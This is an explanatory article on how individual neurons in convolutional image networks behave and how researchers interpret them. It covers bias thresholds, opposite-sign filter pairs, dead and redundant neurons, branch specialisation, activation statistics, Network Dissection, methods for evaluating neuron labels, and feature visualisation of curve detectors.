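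The 0.57 figure cannot be applied directly to convolutional networks, because it comes from a fully connected model whose inputs are independent random numbers and whose labels come from a teacher of exactly the right size. A convolutional layer sees thousands of patches per image, and neighbouring patches are similar, so even counting its examples would be difficult. The theory describes the state a network would settle into, not the path training takes, so a transition that is continuous in the amount of data could still look sudden over time. The calculation also relies on symmetry assumptions whose stability Afanah and Rosenow did not check.

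### Biases as thresholds

Neurons with identical kernels can respond to different inputs if their biases differ. For example, two neurons might share the kernel [-1, 0, 1] but have biases of −0.2 and −0.8.

| Height of the step | Bias −0.2 | Bias −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two neurons have identical kernels, but the first responds to medium and strong edges and the second only to strong ones. This difference also affects training, because a neuron's incoming weights receive a gradient only from inputs that activate it. The step of 0.5 can change only the first kernel, so the kernels may not stay identical for long.

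Each of these neurons responds to everything above its threshold. To respond only to a middle range, the network has to combine several of them in the next layer. Let x be the output of the shared kernel before any bias, and consider

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.7)

| x | First term | Second term | Third term | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
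| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The function is zero up to 0.3, peaks at 0.5 and is zero again from 0.7 on. A neuron that computes it responds to edges of medium contrast but not to faint or strong ones. None of the three neurons that feed it is selective in this way. The selectivity comes from their different biases and from outgoing weights that make their contributions cancel exactly for large x. If the weight of −2 were −1.9, the neuron would also respond to very strong edges.

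#### A neuron that marks an edge by switching off

Biases can also be positive. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) trained a tiny network to estimate the half-width of a pulse, a stretch of constant brightness in the middle of a row of 32 pixels. The network had one filter with five weights, a bias and a ReLU, followed by a final layer with one weight for each position. All the pulses in this version were brighter than their background.

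As expected, the filter learned to take the difference between left and right, but its bias was slightly above zero. A simplified version with the kernel [-1, 0, 1] and a bias of 0.1 shows the effect of this bias.

| Place in the row | Pulse brighter by 0.5 | Pulse brighter by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left edge (dark to bright) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Right edge (bright to dark) | 0 | 0 |

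The activation at the left edge depends on contrast, so it doesn't help in measuring width, but at the right edge it falls from 0.1 to 0 whatever the contrast. Dagès and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, the final layer must use the position of this drop and not the left half of the row. The trained weights closely resembled those they had worked out by hand.

The network uses this neuron to locate bright-to-dark edges, although a researcher who looked for the inputs that activate it most strongly would call it a detector of dark-to-bright edges.

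### Why ReLU favours pairs of opposite sign

The same small network failed when the pulses could be either brighter or darker than the background. A single ReLU neuron keeps only the positive values its kernel computes, and for a dark pulse the drop in brightness moves to the left edge, where the final layer does not detect it. The typical error rose from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, and removing the noise from the data hardly reduced it.

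As in the earlier step example, a second neuron with the negated kernel supplies the other half, and the next layer can add the two activations to respond to both polarities. It can also subtract them, which recovers the kernel's signed output z:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

A negated copy of a neuron is useful only with a one-sided nonlinearity like ReLU. With tanh, an older nonlinearity, the copy adds nothing. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the next layer could get the same result by reversing the sign of an outgoing weight from the original neuron.

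Training also leads neurons to respond to different inputs. A neuron that responds to dark-to-bright edges is inactive for bright-to-dark ones, so those edges can't change its incoming weights. If the network makes errors on bright-to-dark edges, only neurons that are active there can learn to correct them, including any whose random initial weights slightly favour those edges. This would explain the pairs of filters in InceptionV1's first layer, although nobody seems to have tested the explanation by training otherwise identical networks with different nonlinearities.

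Dagès and colleagues worked out by hand two other ways to solve the pulse task for both polarities. One adds a second convolutional layer, and the other uses a single sigmoid neuron, whose activation is flat at both ends.

### Redundant and dead neurons

Some neurons never become specialised. A redundant neuron has nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as another neuron in its layer. Chen and colleagues looked for them in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, using the distance

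2 ‖w(i) − w(j)‖² / ( ‖w(i)‖² + ‖w(j)‖² )

which is zero for identical neurons and 2 for neurons of unrelated direction. In several layers they found large clusters of near-identical neurons, and neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing ones. The number of independent neurons generally fell as the learning rate rose. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that the extra channels were more than the task required.

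Small differences between neurons grow in the plateau example, but noise in training can make them shrink instead. Each training step uses a small random batch of images, so the gradient fluctuates. When two neurons are nearly identical, the average push that separates them and the random fluctuations are both proportional to their difference. Suppose each step multiplies the difference by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks toward zero. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse. A larger learning rate makes the fluctuations stronger, which fits their measurements.

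The networks used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, because ReLU has additional symmetries that complicate the analysis. The results may therefore not carry over exactly to ReLU networks.

A dead neuron is one whose weighted sum plus bias is negative for every training input, as in the earlier example with the kernel [-1, 0, 1] and a bias of −300. Its activation is always zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient, and s(k) is always zero, so its incoming weights and bias receive none either. Only a change in earlier layers can make it active again, and a first-layer neuron has no earlier layers. If training uses weight decay, only the decay changes the weights, so the kernel shrinks towards zero.

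Designers have long tried to keep ReLU neurons from becoming permanently inactive. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that a ReLU neuron can learn as long as at least some training examples give it a positive input. AlexNet's biases started at 1 in three of its five convolutional layers and in its fully connected hidden layers, which gave the neurons positive inputs early on and sped up learning.

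### A network that measures disks

Edge filters, near-duplicates and dead neurons seem to occur together in the two-dimensional version of the pulse experiment. Dagès and colleagues trained networks with a single convolutional layer of 1, 4 or 16 filters to estimate the radius of a disk at the centre of a noisy 32×32 image.

When there was only one filter, it became an edge filter. With 4 or 16, the filters split into types:

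- Edge filters made up at least half of each set in the networks trained on both bright and dark disks.
- Positive averaging filters have only positive weights. These weights were much smaller than those of the edge filters, by several orders of magnitude in some networks, and so were the weights that connect them to the output.
- Negative averaging filters have only negative weights, which were also very small. Pixel values are never negative, so these neurons can only be active if their bias is large enough, and some of them may be dead.
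- Near-zero filters appeared occasionally. In one of them no weight was larger than a billionth, probably because the neuron had died and weight decay had done the rest.

When the disks could be bright or dark, the network with four filters aligned all its edge filters with a single direction, apart from small deviations, and the network with 16 used two directions at right angles. A disk has edges in every direction, so there is no reason to prefer one. Dagès and colleagues found the alignment surprising and could only guess at the reason.

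The extra filters also did little for accuracy. The table gives the root mean squared error in pixels.

| Number of filters | Bright disks only | Bright and dark disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 1.75 |

For bright disks, one edge filter worked almost as well as sixteen assorted ones. For the mixed set, going from one filter to four helped, but the networks still did not learn to measure a radius reliably. Neurons for both polarities preserve the information about an edge, but a single linear layer on top may be unable to turn it into the right answer. The filters in this network sort fairly clearly into types, but it is unclear what the averaging filters contribute. The researchers admit that they don't fully believe their own account of how the network handles mixed disks.

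### Specialised branches

In AlexNet, whole groups of neurons specialised. In every training run, the half of the network on one graphics card learned largely colourless first-layer filters, and the half on the other learned largely coloured ones. The two halves had the same design and random starting weights, so the cause must be the limited connections between them.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) suggests that branches specialise through a feedback loop. A branch is a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to the layers running in parallel with it, such as the first two layers on each of AlexNet's cards. If one card happens to start with slightly more colour filters, features that need colour will form more easily in its second layer. Training those features then favours more colour filters in the first layer, so the small initial difference would grow, as with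 two neurons on the plateau. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not test the loop directly.

The same split also appeared in other architectures whose first layers were divided in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. When the first layer was divided into four branches, one specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium-scale, mostly black-and-white patterns, one in medium-scale colour patterns, and one in coarse colour patterns.

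Most layers of InceptionV1 are divided into branches, each with its own kernel size. In layer mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of 480. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰ respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence against chance, because they treat related neurons as independent and the researchers chose the categories after seeing the neurons. Chance would still be a poor explanation even after a generous correction for these problems.

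Kernel size is a more serious alternative explanation, since curves may be easier to detect with a 5×5 kernel. The researchers reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch groups colour features in one layer and curve features in the other. So kernel size can't fully explain the grouping, though it may contribute.

#### Are branches necessary?

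The same grouping seems to exist in networks without branches. *Branch Specialization* analyses the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which are not divided, to find the main patterns in how their neurons connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to separate coarse features from fine ones. Colour filters and Gabor filters thus tend to feed different neurons even without branches, so dividing the layer may only make an existing grouping visible.

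*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021), a workshop submission, tests the role of design more directly. The researchers trained small two-branch networks on images of Gabor patterns, then silenced one branch at a time to see which task suffered. When one branch was convolutional and the other fully connected, the convolutional branch took over estimating angle and the fully connected one took over estimating average colour in all ten runs. When the two branches were identical convolutional ones and the tasks were estimating angle and size, the branches still specialised, though not always completely.

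The researchers could weaken the effect by alternating between the two tasks instead of training on both at once. The table shows the mean squared error on the angle task.

| Training | Intact | Less important branch silenced | More important branch silenced | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, tasks together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, switching after every pass through the data | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
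| Identical branches, switching after every ten passes | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

In the first two rows, only one branch contributes to the output, and silencing the other has no effect. In the last row, both contribute, but the intact network also performs far worse, so the sharing may partly be a symptom of poor learning. Unlike the counts from InceptionV1, these results show whether the network uses a branch, because they measure how removing it changes the output.

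There is less evidence about deeper layers. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern is so subtle that it may be noise. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples from all five InceptionV1 layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in the layer after that. All of these features draw mainly on neurons in the 5×5 branches. These are selected examples, so they show that specialisation occurs in these layers but not how common it is.

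### Sorting 200 neurons in a digit classifier

Claims about the neurons of InceptionV1 are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what those neurons should respond to. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, created a case with a known answer by training a small convolutional network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes according to a rule he kept secret. He challenged others to work out the rule by examining the network. Two researchers succeeded, and Casper confirmed their solution and revealed the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

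The rule compares each image with one particular picture of a "1". It adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. If the total is small or large, the image belongs to class 1, and if it is medium, to class 0. This is well suited to neurons that compute weighted sums. If every pixel t of the reference picture is either 0 or 1, and x is the corresponding pixel of the image, then

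Σ |x − t| = Σ t − 2 · Σ x · (t − 0.5)

The last sum, called the similarity score here, is a weighted sum of the image's pixels, with positive weights where the "1" is and negative weights everywhere else. The network only has to detect whether this score is very high or very low, and two groups of neurons with opposite weights and suitable thresholds can do that.

The solvers found such groups in the layer of 200 neurons before the output. Feature visualisation, which optimises an image to make a chosen neuron respond strongly, mostly produced either a "1" or its negative. The solvers sorted the neurons into 48 detectors of the "1", 31 detectors of its negative, and 121 dead neurons that never influenced the result. If either group of detectors responded strongly enough, the network chose class 1; otherwise it chose class 0.

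They first tried to test this by setting the activations of a group to zero, expecting this to switch the detectors off. The test failed because the baseline of the opposite detectors was below zero, and setting them to zero pushed almost every image into class 1. When they used each neuron's lowest value in the dataset instead, the results matched their account. Removing the opposite detectors reduced performance to chance level (50%) on images that resembled the negative, but barely affected images that resembled the "1". Removing the 48 detectors of the "1" had the reverse effect.

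#### The resampling test

The solvers then tested the whole classification at once with a method called causal scrubbing. If a hypothesis implies that two images should have the same effect on a neuron, then swapping the neuron's activation on one image for its activation on the other shouldn't change the output. For each image, they replaced the activations of all 200 neurons according to these rules:

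- A dead neuron received its activation on any random image.
- A detector that should be inactive received its activation on another image for which it should be inactive.
- A detector that should be active received its activation on an image with nearly the same similarity score.

After all these swaps, the network gave 93% to 94% of images the same label as before, provided that the similarity scores matched to within about 1%. If the hypothesis were completely wrong, only about half of the labels would have stayed the same, because the two classes are almost equally large.

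This is much stronger evidence than a set of convincing pictures, because it would have revealed any important neurons in the wrong group. It does not confirm that every neuron was grouped correctly, since a few misplaced ones with little influence would hardly have changed the total. The remaining 6% or 7% of labels also show that the account is incomplete.

The case was also unusually favourable. Casper had published the reference picture as a hint, which he later regretted, and one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network. Casper calls it a toy problem, and the task could be solved by comparing each image with a single template. A network that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object can't rely on a single template, and its neurons may not fall into such clear groups.

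## What the distribution of a neuron's activations shows

For most networks, researchers have no known rule or reference image to check a neuron against. To find out what a neuron responds to, they usually start by running thousands of images through the network and recording the neuron's activations.

Each neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer produces a 13×13 map of activations per image, so 10,000 photographs give 1.69 million activations per neuron. Researchers either put all of these into one histogram or first reduce each map to a single number, usually its mean or maximum. A 3×3 map with one activation of 9 and eight zeros has the same mean as a map full of 1s, so the mean cannot distinguish one strong edge from a faint texture everywhere. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) notes that some researchers instead use "neuron" for a single position in the map and call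 the whole map a channel.

The histogram's mean is not very informative because its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its mean activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron outputs zero at every position where the weighted sum plus the bias is zero or less. The share of zeros can be high because the neuron's preferred feature is rare or because the bias is strongly negative. A heavy tail means a few activations are far larger than the rest, as one would expect from a detector of an uncommon feature.

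### Three measures on ten images

Suppose a neuron gives these activations for two images from each of five classes:

| Zebra | Fence | Dog | Sky | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A common sparseness measure, borrowed from neuroscience, compares the squared mean with the mean of the squares:

S = [ 1 − (mean of a)² / (mean of a²) ] / (1 − 1/n)

Here a stands for the activations and n for their number. S is 0 if all the activations are equal and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. In the example, the mean is 1 and the mean of the squares is 4.4, so S = (1 − 1/4.4) / 0.9 = 0.86.

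Excess kurtosis, which earlier sections used to compare filters, is

k = [ mean of (a − μ)⁴ ] / σ⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. The variance here is 3.4 and the mean fourth power is 63.4, so k = 63.4/11.56 − 3 = 2.48.

The class selectivity index uses the labels as well:

CSI = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and m₂ is the mean for all the other classes. The zebras average 4 and the other eight images 0.25, which gives 3.75/4.25 = 0.88.

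The next table shows what happens to the three measures when the activations change.

| Activations | Sparseness | Excess kurtosis | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.86 | 2.48 | 0.88 |
| 1 added to every activation | 0.51 | 2.48 | 0.60 |
| Second zebra's 2 moved to a dog | 0.86 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 for one image, 0 for the rest | 1.00 | 5.11 | 1.00 |

Sparseness and kurtosis don't depend on which images produce the large values, so a neuron that responds to one feature could have the same scores as one that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things. A nearly dead neuron gets the best score on both measures and on the class selectivity index. The index would also give too low a score to a perfect detector of vertical edges, because zebras, fences and cups all have them. It would be informative about edges only if the classes were orientations.

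The bias alone can produce high sparseness. If a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero, its sparseness is 0.68 with a bias of zero. If the bias is two standard deviations below zero, the neuron outputs zero 97.7% of the time and its sparseness rises to 0.99, even though the weighted sum is still only noise.

### A faint edge or a badly aligned one

Even for a true edge filter, a single activation is ambiguous because it depends on both the strength and the direction of the edge. If the brightness across a soft edge rises by g per pixel, at angle θ to the direction that the Sobel kernel responds to most strongly, the weighted sum is 8g·cos θ. The table gives the activations for a faint edge and one twice as strong, with and without a negative bias.

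| Edge and bias | θ = 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, no bias | 40 | 34.6 | 20 | 0 |
| g = 10, no bias | 80 | 69.3 | 40 | 0 |
| g = 5, bias −30 | 10 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 10, bias −30 | 50 | 39.3 | 10 | 0 |

If a neuron has no bias, an activation of 40 can come from a faint edge at the neuron's preferred orientation or from a strong edge 60 degrees away from it. A histogram of its activations on photographs mixes the two cases, because contrast and orientation both vary from patch to patch.

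A tuning curve separates the effect of orientation from the effect of contrast. To measure one, researchers keep the contrast fixed, rotate the edge in small steps and record the activation at each angle. Each row of the table is a coarse tuning curve. The first two rows have the same shape and differ only in height, so dividing each by its peak gives the neuron's orientation preference independently of contrast.

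With a bias, the shape of the curve also changes with contrast. The neuron with a bias of −30 outputs zero beyond 41 degrees for the faint edge and beyond 68 degrees for the strong one. A curve measured only at low contrast would make the neuron look much more selective than it is for strong edges, so researchers need curves at several contrasts. The same method works for more complex shapes, including the curves that some neurons in InceptionV1 detect.

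### Heavy tails from random filters

Edge filters give heavy-tailed responses to photographs, but this does not imply that every neuron with heavy-tailed responses is a detector. One way to test the inference is to apply filters that are clearly not detectors and check whether their responses are also heavy-tailed.

Zeng, Lu and Borji (2017), in *Statistics of deep generated images*, measured the responses of random filters to compare photographs with the output of image generators. They made each filter by filling an 8×8 grid with random numbers between 0 and 1, subtracting the mean so that the weights summed to zero, and scaling the result to length 1. On ImageNet photographs, the responses of three such filters had an average excess kurtosis of about 2.7 to 2.9. On images from a variational autoencoder, one of the generators, the same three filters gave values between 8.4 and 12.8, so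 the difference must come from the images.

Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, reached a similar conclusion from about 4,000 calibrated photographs. They suggested that the responses of zero-sum linear filters in general follow a heavy-tailed "generalised Laplace" distribution:

f(x) ∝ exp( −|x/s|^α )

The constant s sets the width. An α of 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. For the difference in log brightness between neighbouring pixels, the best fit was α = 0.55, and the excess kurtosis was 14.4. Huang and Mumford warn against taking the kurtosis value very seriously, because it is very sensitive to outliers. In the ten-image example, increasing the largest activation from 6 to 12 raises the excess kurtosis from 2.48 to 4.35.

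The tails are heavy because a filter's responses vary much more in patches of a photograph that contain the borders of several objects than in patches that lie entirely within a smooth wall. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) explains the tails as the result of mixing distributions with different widths. Suppose a filter's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in 90% of patches and 5 in the other 10%. Each group has an excess kurtosis of 0, but the combined distribution has an excess kurtosis of 13.5. Normally distributed images can't produce this effect, since every weighted sum of their pixels is also normally distributed.

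A heavy tail in a neuron's activations is evidence of a detector only if it is heavier than the tails that suitable random filters produce on the same images. These filters should have the same size as the neuron's filter, similar smoothness, and weights that sum to zero. The comparison should use either the weighted sums before ReLU or biases that make the random filters active as often as the neuron. For a deeper neuron, the random filters should take their input from the same channels.

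Ricci and colleagues found that kurtosis rose during AlexNet's training as its Gabor filters formed, but this result needs a similar check. Random starting weights don't sum exactly to zero, so an untrained filter responds partly to overall brightness, whose distribution has much lighter tails. Huang and Mumford found an excess kurtosis of only 1.6 for single pixels. Part of the rise may have come from filters losing their response to brightness, regardless of the shape they took on afterwards.

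Other statistics do better against such controls. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) applied two filters of different orientation to photographs and measured how strongly their responses correlated within small neighbourhoods. The correlation was high in many places, as it is along a straight slanted edge, where the horizontal and vertical derivatives rise and fall together. The effect vanished when the researchers randomised the phases of the filters, which keeps the strength of each wave in a filter but destroys their alignment, and when they used noise images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs. Unlike a heavy tail, this statistic depends on orientation in both the filter and the image.

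### Network Dissection

Instead of judging a histogram by its shape, researchers can check what is in the image where the activation is high. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this check with Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The method has four steps:

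1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are in both the marked and the labelled region by the number that are in at least one of them, adding up over the relevant images. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
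4. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and labelled regions cover 100 pixels each and share only 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042, and the neuron passes. But the score also depends on the size of the labelled regions. The marked region covers about 0.5% of all positions, so a label that covers 20% of the pixels can't score above 0.025, even if every marked pixel has that label. Only labels that cover roughly 0.02% to 12.5% of the pixels can pass.

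#### Results by layer

In two versions of AlexNet, one trained on objects and one on scenes, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two convolutional layers, while many more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. This fits the usual account that networks build complex features from simple ones. However, Broden has no label for edges, so the method cannot identify a unit as an edge detector.

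In one test, human raters saw the 15 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the scene network and judged whether a given label described the highlighted regions. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as interpretable if the raters accepted a label that a person had written earlier. The last two rows show the share of labels for these neurons that raters found accurate, with a second group of raters judging the human-written labels.

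| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where edge filters are most common. One neuron in the fourth layer, which a person had labelled "horizontal lines", received the automatic label "crosswalk". Crosswalks consist of parallel lines, but someone who read only the label would think that the neuron detected crosswalks specifically.

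#### Rotating the neurons

Bau and colleagues also used the method to compare individual neurons with random mixtures of them. They replaced the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of the scene network with mixtures, using a random rotation like the one that turned an edge kernel and an averaging kernel into two blends. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so no information was lost. Yet the number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

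This result contradicts an earlier finding that random mixtures of neurons are as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves. The filter covariances used in theories of early training cannot show it, because a rotation leaves them unchanged. However, single neurons do not need a special role for the network to be accurate. A version with batch normalisation had far fewer detectors but was slightly more accurate, at 50.5% compared with 50.0%.

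*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method's standards, noting that even the best example neurons in the 2017 study had an IoU of at most 0.3 and that the study gave no reason for setting the threshold at 0.04. Bau and colleagues had reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a neuron with an IoU of 0.05 is a good detector. High overlap with a concept also does not establish that the network uses the neuron for that concept.

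### What the strongest activations leave out

Network Dissection ignores the lowest 99.5% of a neuron's activations, and many other methods use only the 10 or 20 images with the highest activations. Suppose that 98% of the patches in the top 0.5% contain a vertical edge, but so do 10% of the other patches. Vertical edges then appear in about 10.4% of all patches, and fewer than one in twenty of those patches are in the top 0.5%, even though the neuron looks like an almost perfect detector from its top images. Either the neuron misses most vertical edges, or it responds to something more specific, such as vertical edges with very high contrast.

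The top images are also a poor guide to when a neuron affects the output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated the share of the total change that came from the highest-ranked images.

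| Images included, strongest activations first | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over all the images. This makes sense for edge filters, since nearly every photograph contains edges somewhere. The measure adds up the absolute size of every change, so it may overstate the importance of weak activations by counting many small, haphazard effects. But that can hardly explain why the top 100 of 50,000 images account for so little.

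A neuron's weaker activations can also come from entirely different things than its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector.

#### Labels for each range of activations

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended Network Dissection to the whole range of a neuron's activations. They sorted each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for the combination of up to three labels, such as "A or B" or "A and not B", that best matched each range.

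The researchers also ran the method on untrained networks, where every activation range received a default label that covers much of any photograph, such as "black or blue or grey". Without this comparison, they might have mistaken neurons with these labels for colour detectors. In a trained ResNet-18, the lowest range had a default label for 93% of the neurons examined, the second-lowest for 37%, and the top three for almost none. Weak activations are therefore often uninformative, but those in the middle usually aren't.

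The labels often became more specific as the activation rose. One neuron responded to streets in general at low activations and to particular street scenes at higher ones. Others responded to unrelated things, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers judged that about 85% of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used only the highest activations. These counts are subjective, and examining five activation ranges gives more chances to find an unrelated label than examining one.

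#### Below zero

Activations recorded after ReLU don't show whether an input strongly suppresses a neuron or merely fails to excite it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues argue in *What is Missing?* (2026) that suppression can be an important part of what a neuron encodes. For example, a neuron that helps to identify Irish setters may receive negative input when the image contains the snout of another breed.

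They recommend searching for the inputs that give the lowest value before ReLU as well as those that give the highest. For an edge filter, the lowest values would come from edges of the opposite polarity. A low value alone does not prove that a feature suppresses the neuron, because something else in the image may be responsible. By their definition, a feature suppresses the neuron only if adding it to an otherwise unchanged image lowers the activation.

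### Testing the labels

By 2025, researchers had replaced Network Dissection's fixed list of labels in several ways. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists methods that use logical combinations of labels, weighted sums of concepts, or descriptions from models that process both images and text. One of them, CLIP-Dissect, needs no labelled pixels because it uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well text matches an image.

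The overlap score has held up better than its threshold. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. They randomly removed half the images that fit a label, or added about as many that did not fit, and required the score to drop in both cases. Only five scores passed, including IoU and the correlation between activation and label. Bau and colleagues had tested their labels by asking people whether the top images fit. This method failed completely when the label became too broad, because if a neuron responds only to dogs and cats, "animal" fits its top images just as well as "pet". In a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal".

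On neurons whose function was already known, correlation had the highest average score, 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for judging top images. It lost this advantage when half the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and half from random images, with its score falling to 0.66. Researchers who deliberately sample every range of activation strengths should therefore weight each range by how common it is before calculating an overall score.

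Labels can also be tested by generating new images from them. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first discarded neurons without a clear preference, using the ratio of the 99th percentile of the activations to their median. They then proposed labels for the remaining neurons, generated images from each label and measured how often these images activated the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top images had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron was activated by 26% of the images generated from the beard label and 98% of those generated from the coat label.

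In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the average rate was 45% for Network Dissection's labels, 58% for CLIP-Dissect's and 86% for those of Ji and colleagues. But this test favours labels that are too narrow. Pictures of black cats will activate a neuron that responds to all cats, so "black cat" would pass easily. The ratio used to select neurons also measures how heavy the tail is, and heavy tails can come from the images.

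The latest methods still disagree about individual neurons. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine labels, gives an example from a vision transformer, a type of network not built on convolution. *LINE* labelled the neuron "killer whale", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "figs", and a third method, INVERT, labelled it "butterfly". All three labels scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on AUC, the probability that a random image fitting the label activates the neuron more strongly than a random image that doesn't. This form of AUC failed one of Oikarinen and colleagues' two tests, because for rare concepts it hardly drops when a label becomes too narrow. The neuron may well respond to both whales and figs, since *LINE*'s second choice was "fig", with almost the same activation as its first.

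## How a detector is traced and tested in deeper layers

Automatic labelling covers thousands of neurons but provides little evidence about any one of them, so a single neuron can end up with the labels "killer whale", "figs" and "butterfly". A team at OpenAI instead spent months studying ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that most researchers agree that networks detect edges, while many are sceptical that they detect things like ears and cars. Curves lie between the two. They are also easy to draw, and the ten curve-detecting neurons are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace their inputs all the way back. Each neuron responds to curved lines and outlines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and responds most strongly to a different orientation from the others.

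It takes more than one test to establish that these neurons are curve detectors. The tests have to show that the curve itself causes the response, not something that usually accompanies it, and that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve but not to unrelated things.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and changes every pixel in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

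x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η is the step size. The computer repeats the step many times. For a first-layer neuron, the gradient is the filter's weights, so the image turns into a picture of the filter. For a deeper neuron, the gradient keeps changing because the ReLU neurons in between switch on and off as the image changes. Used alone, this method tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers usually shift and rotate the image a little between steps.

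For the ten neurons, this always produced curves. The team also optimised several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, and still got only curves. If a neuron had responded equally well to curves and cat faces, the images would probably have included both. The images also had contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it. The team has several guesses about the short lines but no settled explanation.

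The method changes pixels only to increase the activation, so the result is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. But it only shows what produces the strongest possible response, and a neuron might also respond weakly to something quite different.

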